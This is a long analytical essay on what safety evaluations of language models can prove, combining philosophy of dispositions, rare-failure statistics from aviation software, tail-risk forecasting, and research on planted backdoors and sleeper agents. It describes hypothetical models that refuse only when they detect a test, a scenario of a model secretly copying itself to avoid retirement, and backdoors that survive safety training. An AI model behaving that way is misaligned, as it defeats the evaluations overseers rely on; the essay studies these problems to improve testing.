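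In 2008, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman imagined a very delicate crystal glass that is fragile even though it can survive a strong force arriving at exactly the right point and angle. On their proposal, as Hájek quotes it, something is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in *most* cases of dropping. More generally, it has to respond in a suitable proportion of cases, which may be low. Hájek points out that people might call rattlesnakes disposed to attack when provoked, even if they attack less than half the time, because other snakes attack far less. On this account, a poison with an antidote can still be poisonous if few of the people who swallow it also take the antidote.

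But a proportion of cases has no definite value until we specify how to count them. Suppose that a glass breaks when dropped from more than 0.8 metres, and consider drops from anywhere up to 2 metres. If every height counts equally, the glass breaks in 60% of cases. Its landing speed is proportional to the square root of the height, so if every landing speed counts equally, it breaks in only 37%. The same glass is therefore disposed to break under the first way of counting but not under the second.

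For a language model, the choice of weighting matters much more. Suppose a five-token phrase makes a model comply with any request, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If every possible 100-token input counts equally, about 1 in 10^23 contain the phrase. Among messages from people who have learnt the phrase and want a weapon, the share could be close to one. The model's parameters don't determine which weighting to use, so people have to choose one according to what they want the safety claim to protect against.

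Gebharter (2021) concluded in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* that some conditional accounts handle some of the counterexamples, but none handles all of them satisfactorily.

### A model that behaves well only in tests

Suppose a model gives untrained people working instructions for a weapon, but refuses if something in its input marks the situation as a test. The mark might be a suspiciously tidy scenario or a made-up company name. Evaluators make the request 10,000 times, always with such marks present, and the model refuses every time. This model is hypothetical, but some real models can recognise tests.

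Testing a model doesn't change its weights. It changes the model's activations, the intermediate values that the model computes afresh for each input. Like the vibrations in a struck glass, activations are part of how the stimulus produces the response. The basis that Lewis's analysis holds fixed therefore has to be the weights. Since the test doesn't alter them, this is not a fink, even though the danger disappears under testing.

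A real fink would have to replace the weights. Suppose the company's server loads a more cautious model whenever the evaluators log in. Their clean results then apply only to the cautious model. Lewis discussed cases like this, in which an earlier event removes the disposition before the stimulus arrives. If the request arrived with the past exactly as it was, nobody would have logged in, so the original weights would still be in place and the model would give the instructions. This conditional describes the original model correctly, but the evaluators cannot test it through their account, because they have to log in before they can ask. They can, however, check that the company runs the same weights for them as for its customers.

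If we describe this as a mask, the weights contain one mechanism that produces the instructions and another that blocks the first when signs of a test are present. On this description, the model has the dangerous disposition all along. If the safety claim is about dispositions, it is false even while the model is refusing, and it would be false even if nobody outside a test ever asked for the instructions. The 10,000 refusals are about as much evidence of safety as 10,000 knocks on the box are evidence that the glass inside isn't fragile. The evaluators should look inside the model for the blocking mechanism and try to switch it off.

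It may be better to say that the evaluators used the wrong stimulus. The model is disposed to refuse requests that carry the marks of a test and to comply with requests that do not. Nothing blocks or removes either disposition. The evaluators triggered the first disposition 10,000 times but never created the conditions for the second. They have excellent evidence that the model would refuse if they asked again in the same way, but very little about what it would do if a customer asked. They could fix this by making requests without the marks of a test, if they can find out what those marks are.

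This last description fits the invented model best because it covers only what the model does. The mask description adds a claim about mechanism, that the weights contain a tendency to comply which something else suppresses. That may be wrong, since the weights may simply compute a different answer when the marks are present. If researchers disabled one component and the model then gave instructions in the middle of a test, that would be a good reason to speak of a mask. The narrower description would still be true, just as a poison masked by an antidote still kills when taken without one.

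The company's claim was about untrained people in general, so it is false whether we describe the cause as a fink, a mask or a narrow stimulus. To find the fault, the company would have to compare weights if the cause is a fink, search for a mechanism if it is a mask, and redesign its tests if it is a narrow stimulus.

### Capability and propensity

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), also use an "if" to define capability. They propose that a model has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at doing X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid assuming that models are agents. To test such a claim, evaluators need queries that give the model an opportunity to do X, and a criterion for success. For the weapons claim, the queries might be requests in various wordings, and success might mean that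 biologists judge the steps workable.

The invented model has this capability throughout. The 10,000 refusals are no evidence against it, because the model did not try. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, contrast capability with propensity and give the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains. If harm comes only from successful attempts, the two are related as follows:

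P(harm in C) = P(tries in C) × P(succeeds in C, given that it tries)

Capability concerns the last factor, and propensity concerns what the model tends to do, which depends on both. If a model would succeed in 90% of attempts but never tries in a test, the probability of harm in that test is 0. If it tries in one customer conversation in a thousand, the probability is 0.0009 per conversation. A test in which the model does not try can support a claim about its propensity in similar conditions, but it cannot show that the model is unable to do harm. The formula leaves out harm that a model causes without trying, such as bad medical advice meant to help.

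It also matters what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin take a language model to be the function that its architecture and weights compute, which scores each possible next token. They treat content filters, hidden prompts and the token-sampling procedure as background conditions. This division is a convention, and they suggest that a feature belongs to the model to the extent that evaluators keep it fixed in every test.

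The convention suits Lewis's principle that exact intrinsic duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. By this principle, a thief who copies the weights has a model as dangerous as the original. The filter stays at the company. Hájek rejects the principle. He says a match in his kitchen is disposed to light but a duplicate in a vacuum is not, and he would include the surroundings in the description of the stimulus. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and say that the disposition to perform tasks belongs to an agent together with its context. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, which together will light any bulb screwed into the socket, though no one or two of them will. Likewise, a set of weights cannot order laboratory materials alone, but it might with a browser and a supplier account. Lewis's approach is better for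 asking what a thief would get, and Barack and Jaegle's is better for asking what a customer's installation might do.

Many assessments describe a situation to a model in a few sentences and offer it a choice of actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a prompt that tells a model its weights will be retired tomorrow and asks whether it will secretly copy itself. They then show what an agent in that situation might receive: chat about lunch, a fire-safety policy, gossip about a competitor and an email announcing an upgrade. Nobody tells the agent that the upgrade means retirement or suggests copying anything. Its possible actions also differ from a choice between two written answers. The questionnaire tests a disposition to answer questions about copying, while the safety claim is about a disposition to copy. The two researchers accept that whether one predicts the other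 is an open empirical question, and they call their evidence that it does not preliminary.

### One harmful reply in a million

Suppose that a different model writes a harmful reply to a certain request with probability one in a million, and that each reply is an independent random draw. Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, a 2014 draft, that statements like "if a customer made the request tomorrow, the reply would be harmless" are false, although most people would accept this one. On his view, we can say only that a harmless reply is extremely likely.

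Hájek borrows two stories from Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and someone runs off with it before they can see the result. One is sure that it landed heads and the other that it landed tails, so one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before they can toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. This time, no fact seems to make either of them right. Hájek thinks that both are wrong, and that they would be just as wrong if the coin were heavily biased.

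His argument against relying on a high probability uses two principles:

Suppose q would have a very high chance of being true if p were true. Then, on the High Chance principle, q would be true if p were true.

Agglomeration is the principle that if q would be true if p were true, and r would be true if p were true, then q and r would both be true if p were true.

Now suppose that customers make the request 100 million times. The first reply would have a 99.9999% chance of being harmless, so by the high-chance principle it would be harmless. The same goes for the second reply, and for every other. By agglomeration, all 100 million replies would be harmless. But the probability of that is

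0.999999^100,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10^-44

and the expected number of harmful replies is 100. It is therefore almost certain that at least one reply would be harmful, and by the high-chance principle at least one would be. The two principles together imply that all the replies would be harmless and that not all of them would be. Requiring a higher chance does not help, because one can always imagine a longer series of requests. Hájek keeps agglomeration, which seems hard to deny, and gives up the high-chance principle.

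Hájek reaches the same conclusion through the word "might". If a customer made the request, the model might give a harmful reply, and it sounds contradictory to add that it would give a harmless one. Someone could object that the "would" claim is still true on Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, because a one-in-a-million event is so strange that worlds containing it are far from ours. Hájek answers that this amounts to denying that the model might give a harmful reply, and that a small chance is no reason to deny it.

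Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part B*, counts a would-conditional as true, or approximately true, when the chance of the outcome given the "if" clause is very high. If "very high" can mean less than 1, a company may say of each reply that it would be harmless, but can't conclude from this that all of them would be. Followers of Stalnaker can say that there is a fact about each reply that nobody can know. Hájek himself allows that people can properly assert many of these conditionals even though they are false.

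A company does not have to wait for philosophers to settle this, because all sides accept the probability for a single reply and expect about 100 harmful replies in 100 million. "It would refuse" leaves out that probability, so a more informative claim is "If someone made the request, the chance of a harmful reply would be one in a million." Hájek's argument does not undermine this claim, because the circumstances can fix a chance without fixing the outcome. The claim also implies that the probability of at least one harmful reply is about 0.1% in a thousand requests and 63% in a million. Evaluators would need statistical methods to estimate so small a rate.

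The rate still needs a description of the requests it covers. Hájek imagines a fragile glass with one strong spot, where a blow would almost certainly do no damage. Even "if someone struck it, it would *probably* break" is then false, because the blow might land on that spot. Similarly, suppose a model's average rate of harmful replies is one in a million because one wording always gets a harmful reply and the others never do. It is false that a request would have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, since the chance would be 1 for that wording and 0 for any other.

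A computer usually makes its "random" draws by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed. If everything else repeats exactly, the seed determines the reply. But "if a customer made the request" doesn't specify the seed. About one seed in a million leads to a harmful reply, and the customer might get one of those, so the conditional fails for the same reason as the one about the glass with the strong spot.

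### Cutting off improbable tokens

A model that can draw any token in its vocabulary can produce almost any reply, but developers often limit which tokens it can draw. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.95. Both discard the remaining tokens and scale up the probabilities of those they keep.

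Nucleus sampling can make a would-conditional strictly true. Suppose a refusal begins with "I", which has probability 0.97, and harmful replies can only begin with "First", which has probability 0.000001. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps only "I". The probability of a harmful reply to this input is then exactly zero, and barring a fault in the hardware or software, the model would not give one.

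Truncation does not remove other harmful replies. A reply made of 20 successive tokens, each with probability 0.5, also has a probability of about one in a million. But each token is among the most likely at its position, so nucleus sampling with a total of 0.95 keeps them all. Truncation can even make harm slightly more likely. If the first token of a refusal has probability 0.93 and the first token of a harmful reply has 0.03, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of others, nucleus sampling keeps only those two and raises the harmful token's probability from 0.03 to about 0.031.

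Harding and Sharadin treat the sampling rule as a background condition, not as part of the model. A claim that depends on truncation is therefore about the company's system, and anyone with the weights can run them with a different rule. Truncation also does not protect against a phrase that makes the harmful tokens the most probable.

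## Aircraft software: how much a clean test record supports

Long before AI developers did, aviation engineers had to show that certain failures were very rare. Their most quoted requirement is that a civil airliner should have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, trace it to an advisory circular of the US Federal Aviation Administration and point out that it is less extreme than it sounds. If one critical system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

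The circular left software faults out of the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if the figure comes from an analysis of acceptable risk, it has to cover every cause of a crash. But that would require showing that a program failed less than once in a billion hours, which they argued testing could not do. Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993.

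The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said at a conference in 1969, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." This is a good objection to citing tests as evidence for the strict claim that a program has no bugs. But the aviation requirement is about a failure rate, so we still need to work out how much a clean test record supports it.

Butler and Finelli explain that software does not wear out, and that any faults in it are there from the start. A program still has a failure rate because its environment supplies an unpredictable series of inputs, a few of which trigger a fault. The rate therefore depends on the environment as well as the program. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

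### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. We can ask how large p would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to a medical readership in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

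If the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on how plausible low rates were before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

The same reasoning applies to hours of running. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of t clean hours is e^(−λt), and the upper bound on λ is about 3/t. To lower the bound to one in a billion per hour, testers need 3 billion clean hours, which is about 342,000 years for one aircraft. If one failure occurs during testing, the bound rises to about 4.7/t and they need 4.7 billion hours.

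Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers should expect to wait about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for one failure. With 10 copies running at once, the wait is about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. They added that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

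Testing faster than real time does not help much either, because a flight controller already takes ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive only one input a day in use. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, such a system would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli set these systems aside because they are not usually real-time.

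### What a clean past predicts

A passenger wants to know the probability that the next flight will be safe, rather than an upper bound on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this probability with Bayes' theorem. They started with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and then gave more weight to the rates that made the test result likely.

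Suppose that the software has run for t₀ hours without failing. A flat prior treats every value of λ as equally plausible beforehand. Since a rate of λ gives the clean run a probability of e^(−λt₀), the updated density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). To find the chance of t more clean hours, we average e^(−λt) over that density:

P(t more clean hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is 1/2, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. It has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million hours without one. A program must already have run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of doing so for a billion more.

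A flat prior is an odd way to represent ignorance, because it treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as just as likely as a rate between 0 and 1. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that it was unrealistic, so they also considered an engineer who already had some confidence in the software. They asked what the engineer would have to believe before testing in order to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the software had a 50% chance of lasting a million more. In one of their examples, the engineer has to believe before the test that the software has a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raises that to 50%, so the engineer had nearly all of this confidence before testing.

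Strong prior confidence needs support, which might come from the developer's track record. With a flat prior on a development method's success rate, if the method has produced n ultra-reliable products in n attempts, the probability that the next will also be ultra-reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, this is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will not be ultra-reliable. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. An AI developer who cites ten well-behaved earlier models has the same difficulty, especially if the new model is the first with a web browser.

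Another candidate is redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. Their failure rates can be multiplied together only if the versions fail independently, and experiments found that they failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A company that multiplies the failure rate of its model by that of its content filter also assumes independence. If each misses one harmful request in a thousand, the pair misses one in a million only if the filter is no more likely to miss the requests that the model misses than any others.

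### Fixing faults and testing again

Developers usually fix the faults they find and test again, so one could try to predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from its improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of inputs after testers removed the first bug, but on only 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for a flight controller after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

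Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so the only way to become confident in the repaired program is to run it for a long time. This is a bigger problem for a language model, because retraining it to remove one behaviour can change weights that affect many others, so clean trials from before the retraining are evidence about a different model.

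Without a mathematical proof, then, someone has to accept the software on other grounds. The aviation software standard gives guidelines on good practice instead of setting a number for the probability of software errors, on the grounds that no available method estimated it well enough. IEC 61508, an international standard on functional safety, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard also describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

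Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate protection. For the weapons claim, the equivalent would be a check outside the model, such as a laboratory supplier who vets every order.

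### Weighing a clean record for a language model

By the rule of three, a company needs about 3 million clean trials to claim that its model gives harmful instructions in fewer than one in a million requests. Most test sets are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates what a smaller clean record supports. The paper is a July 2026 preprint, and Kaur works at the security firm APIsec Research Labs. Kaur claims no new mathematics and credits the underlying result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

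Suppose that the model's harm rate is either p1, which is too high, or p0, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the clean record under p1 divided by its probability under p0:

Λ = [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

We update by multiplying the prior odds of p1 against p0 by Λ. A Λ of 1 would mean the record was no evidence either way, and a value below 1 favours the acceptable rate.

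A clean test record is much weaker evidence against rare failures than against common ones. Suppose a model has a clean record on 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests). That record is 0.77 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at a rate of 0.05%, so Λ = 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, 457 clean prompts give a Λ of about 0.1, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 9%.

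These figures also depend on the alternative rate used for comparison. Kaur compares each rate with half that rate, because developers often claim to have halved a risk. A clean record barely distinguishes such similar rates. If we instead compare a rate of 0.001 with a model that never fails, the same 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.59. That is stronger evidence, but a model with a rate of 0.001 would still produce a clean record 59% of the time.

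A test record with a single failure can still count in a model's favour. In 520 prompts, we would expect about 5 harmful replies at a rate of 1%, and between 2 and 3 at a rate of 0.5%. Seeing exactly one is almost seven times as likely at the lower rate, so it is evidence for that rate over the higher one.

How small the ratio Λ needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator thinks the two rates equally likely and considers releasing a model with the unacceptable rate 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying one with the acceptable rate. Release is then reasonable only if Λ is at most 0.01. When the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, reaching that threshold takes about 914 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, about 9,200 if it is 0.1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%. This is one way to set a standard for "establish", though people will disagree about the prior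 odds and how bad each mistake would be.

### What counts as a trial

Testing for 3 billion flight hours is impractical, but a company may be able to collect 3 billion replies from a language model, because it can run many copies at once and its customers may send billions of requests a day. Even for agents that work for hours at a time, 342,000 copies would accumulate 3 billion hours in a year, at great expense. A person or an automated judge also has to check each reply. If an automated judge misses one harmful reply in ten, a clean record of n replies gives an upper bound of about 3/(0.9n) on the harm rate, even if nothing else is wrong with the test.

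Running more copies only helps if the trials are independent. A million random draws from copies answering the same prompt give a very good estimate of the harm rate for that prompt, but almost no information about any other. Test prompts also tend to come in families of paraphrases, and a model that refuses one member of a family is more likely to refuse the rest.

A rough correction for this, from survey statistics, is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

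Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The developers sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, and for four prompts they judged at least one reply more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the risk to customers depends on the share of replies that are harmful, and the developers did not report in the card how many of the 1,640 replies were. They did report that one of the four prompts produced bad replies about half the time.

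An expert who attacks a model with a hundred messages, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial. But that one campaign may provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose such a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio for the model being dangerous rather than acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. If a dangerous model responds dangerously to a fixed prompt at a rate of 0.001 and an acceptable one at 0.0005, testers would need about 4,400 fixed prompts with no dangerous responses to reach the same ratio.

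Kaur invented those success rates to illustrate the point. To replace the 90% figure with a real estimate, testers need to try the campaign on a model they know is dangerous. Developers often build such models, Kaur says, but almost never report the success rate. The estimate also may not apply to a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### When use differs from testing

These bounds apply to the test distribution. To extend them to deployment, we need to know how far the two distributions can differ. Suppose no kind of request is more than w times as common in use as it was in testing. Then the harm rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing, and n clean trials give an upper bound of about 3w/n. Three million clean trials support a bound of one in a million if w is 1, but only one in 10,000 if w is 100. If some kind of request appears in use but never appeared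 in testing, no finite w works and the clean record puts no limit on the harm.

Aviation engineers can record data from real flights and build tests from it. AI developers can similarly build tests from ordinary conversations, but published test sets look rather different from those conversations. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users had typed. By two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions.

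This doesn't show that the test sets are bad, because their designers wanted them to resemble attacks, and ordinary users mostly do not attack the model. The weapons claim depends on how the tests compare with the requests of people who want weapons, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use for that comparison. An attacker also chooses requests after seeing how the model responds, so w can grow after release. Two models can behave the same on every test and differently afterwards, and in that case no increase in n helps.

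### Forecasting from near misses

Engineers can test a bridge with more weight than it will carry in use, and if it holds, they have good reason to trust it under lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini argued that this rarely works for software, because programs fail on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. Testers have something closer to a measure of stress for language models, since they can calculate or estimate how likely a model was to give a harmful reply even when it gave a harmless one.

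*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this to predict failures that had not yet happened. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose models they tested. For each test query they measured an elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both get refusals in testing look the same in a plain test record, even if one has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance.

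The researchers turned each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then at the top end

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to see how high the worst query would score in a much larger set.

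To illustrate the line with invented numbers, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-9, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-6. Making the queries ten times rarer multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. If the pattern holds, one query in 10,000 will reach 10^-4, and one in 100,000 will reach about 10^-2.7, or 1 in 460. A test of 1,000 queries might therefore produce no harmful replies and still show that a set of 100,000 is likely to include a query with a substantial chance of eliciting one.

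To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 72% of forecasts across all settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

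A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean record alone gives no estimate of the worst query's success rate. A more serious limitation is that most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, because that takes little compute, though a model can express the same instructions in many ways. A smaller experiment counted a reply as harmful if it contained a telltale keyword, and the researchers' predictions of when the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. They also assumed throughout that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their largest query sets were small compared with real use.

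### Later checks on the forecasts

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times and had a separate model judge every reply. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. After 10,000 random samples, 74% had received at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A test with one answer per request would have missed nearly all the requests that drew a harmful reply in repeated sampling.

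Drawing ten thousand samples per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's activations to make an unsafe version that gave harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if the unsafe version gives a particular harmful reply with probability 0.2 and the original gives it with probability 0.00002, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful reply. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, this method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling. But when the number of samples is limited, the estimate will be too low if the unsafe version hardly ever gives some of the harmful replies that the original can give.

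Using these better measurements of individual queries, Angell and colleagues report accurately predicting both average and worst-case harm on untested queries. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement for one wording is a poor predictor for another.

Schwarzer and Niekum got a much less favourable result in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They took prompts from real conversations that someone had marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. In one example with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, they used 250 test prompts to forecast the worst case in a deployment set of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about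 60. They chose that example to show a large error, but the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the prompts between the two sets at random, so a difference between testing and use does not explain the low forecasts. Their analysis also shows that chance usually makes such forecasts too high, which fits what Jones and colleagues saw. Something else must therefore have made these forecasts too low. The highest scores may rise faster than the straight line, or the small set may be missing a rare kind of prompt that scores much higher than the rest. If one prompt in 1,000 is of that kind, a test of 250 prompts has a 78% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 2,050 prompts has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

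Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common ones can do well. They propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. To stop the model from becoming predictable by becoming worse, they allow only changes that lower a prompt's risk score. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a median factor of 3.3. The training relies on a large set of prompts that contains the rare kinds, so there is little reason to expect it to help with kinds of prompt that nobody has collected.

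## Models that agree on every test and differ afterwards

We cannot use a clean test record, however long, to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that would have given the same answers. Philosophers say that such evidence underdetermines the choice between the two. For any clean record, we can describe a dangerous model that would have produced it.

The simplest example of a program that passes every test but is still dangerous is a look-up table. Suppose evaluators send a model 10,000 requests for help with a weapon and it refuses them all. A program that stores those 10,000 requests, refuses them and complies with every other request would have the same record. A look-up table can also seem more capable than it is. If it stored a working answer to each of the evaluators' questions, it would seem to have a dangerous capability, but it could not answer any other question.

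A language model is large enough to contain such a table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10,000 requests of 100 tokens each take up about 2 megabytes, while a model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. People are confident that no real language model is a look-up table of this kind because they know something about how developers train models, which they did not learn from the 10,000 refusals.

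### Planted triggers

A more realistic bad twin contains a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked how well a dishonest supplier could hide one. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The classifier performs well on applications that the bank kept back for testing. But the company can get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits, and it could sell this service to applicants.

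Their first result applies to any model and uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The supplier adds a backdoor, a routine that looks for a valid signature hidden in the input and, if it finds one, returns whatever answer the key holder wants. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure that only sends inputs and reads outputs can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Unlike a look-up table, which fails on any new question, the altered model would pass any test that people without the key could feasibly devise. Further training by gradient descent, the usual method, does not necessarily remove the backdoor.

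Under the first result, someone who reads the model's code could still find the routine. The second result covers this kind of inspection too, but only for two simple types of network, one based on random Fourier features and the other with a single hidden layer. The supplier uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm draws. Even if the customer gets the weights, the data and those random numbers, no efficient procedure can distinguish the network from one trained without tampering, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

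Neither type of network is a language model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) surveys later proofs that extend the idea to some image-recognition networks and, for one class of deep networks, to inspectors with unlimited computing power. In all of these proofs, the attacker constructs the weights.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave badly when a trigger was present and well otherwise. They then tried to remove the bad behaviour with standard safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the behaviour survived all three, and adversarial training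 taught the models to hide it better. A company that tested such a model before and after adversarial training would see the model's test results improve, although it still behaved badly when the trigger appeared.

This is probably because training changes weights in response to the outputs a model gives during training. If the trigger never comes up, those outputs are already good, and nothing directly changes the part of the model that responds to the trigger. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also concludes that unintended deception will be at least as hard to remove, since the researchers failed even when they knew what to look for. This doesn't follow, because Hubinger and colleagues trained the behaviour in directly, and deception that arises as a by-product of ordinary training might be more or less fragile.

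Researchers have since had more success by looking inside models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of a white-box method on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent. The prompts the method ranked highest were close in meaning to the trigger, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour. A black-box tester who typed the same prompts would have seen only good behaviour, but the method's ranking gave an auditor a strong hint about where to search. Khilar cites a scanner that detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents, with no false alarms, by running each suspect model under hundreds of settings.

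However, finding a mechanism that responds to a trigger does not establish what the model would do. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless triggers that make a model continue English text in French or German. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later training can stop an agent from carrying out the harmful action even though it still recognises the trigger. An auditor who found only that the agent still recognised the trigger could wrongly conclude that it was still dangerous.

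### How wrong an estimate of risk can be

A trigger can arise without anyone planting it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers tested it on data with very little snow. Snow is the trigger, and a customer in a snowy region encounters it on nearly every trip.

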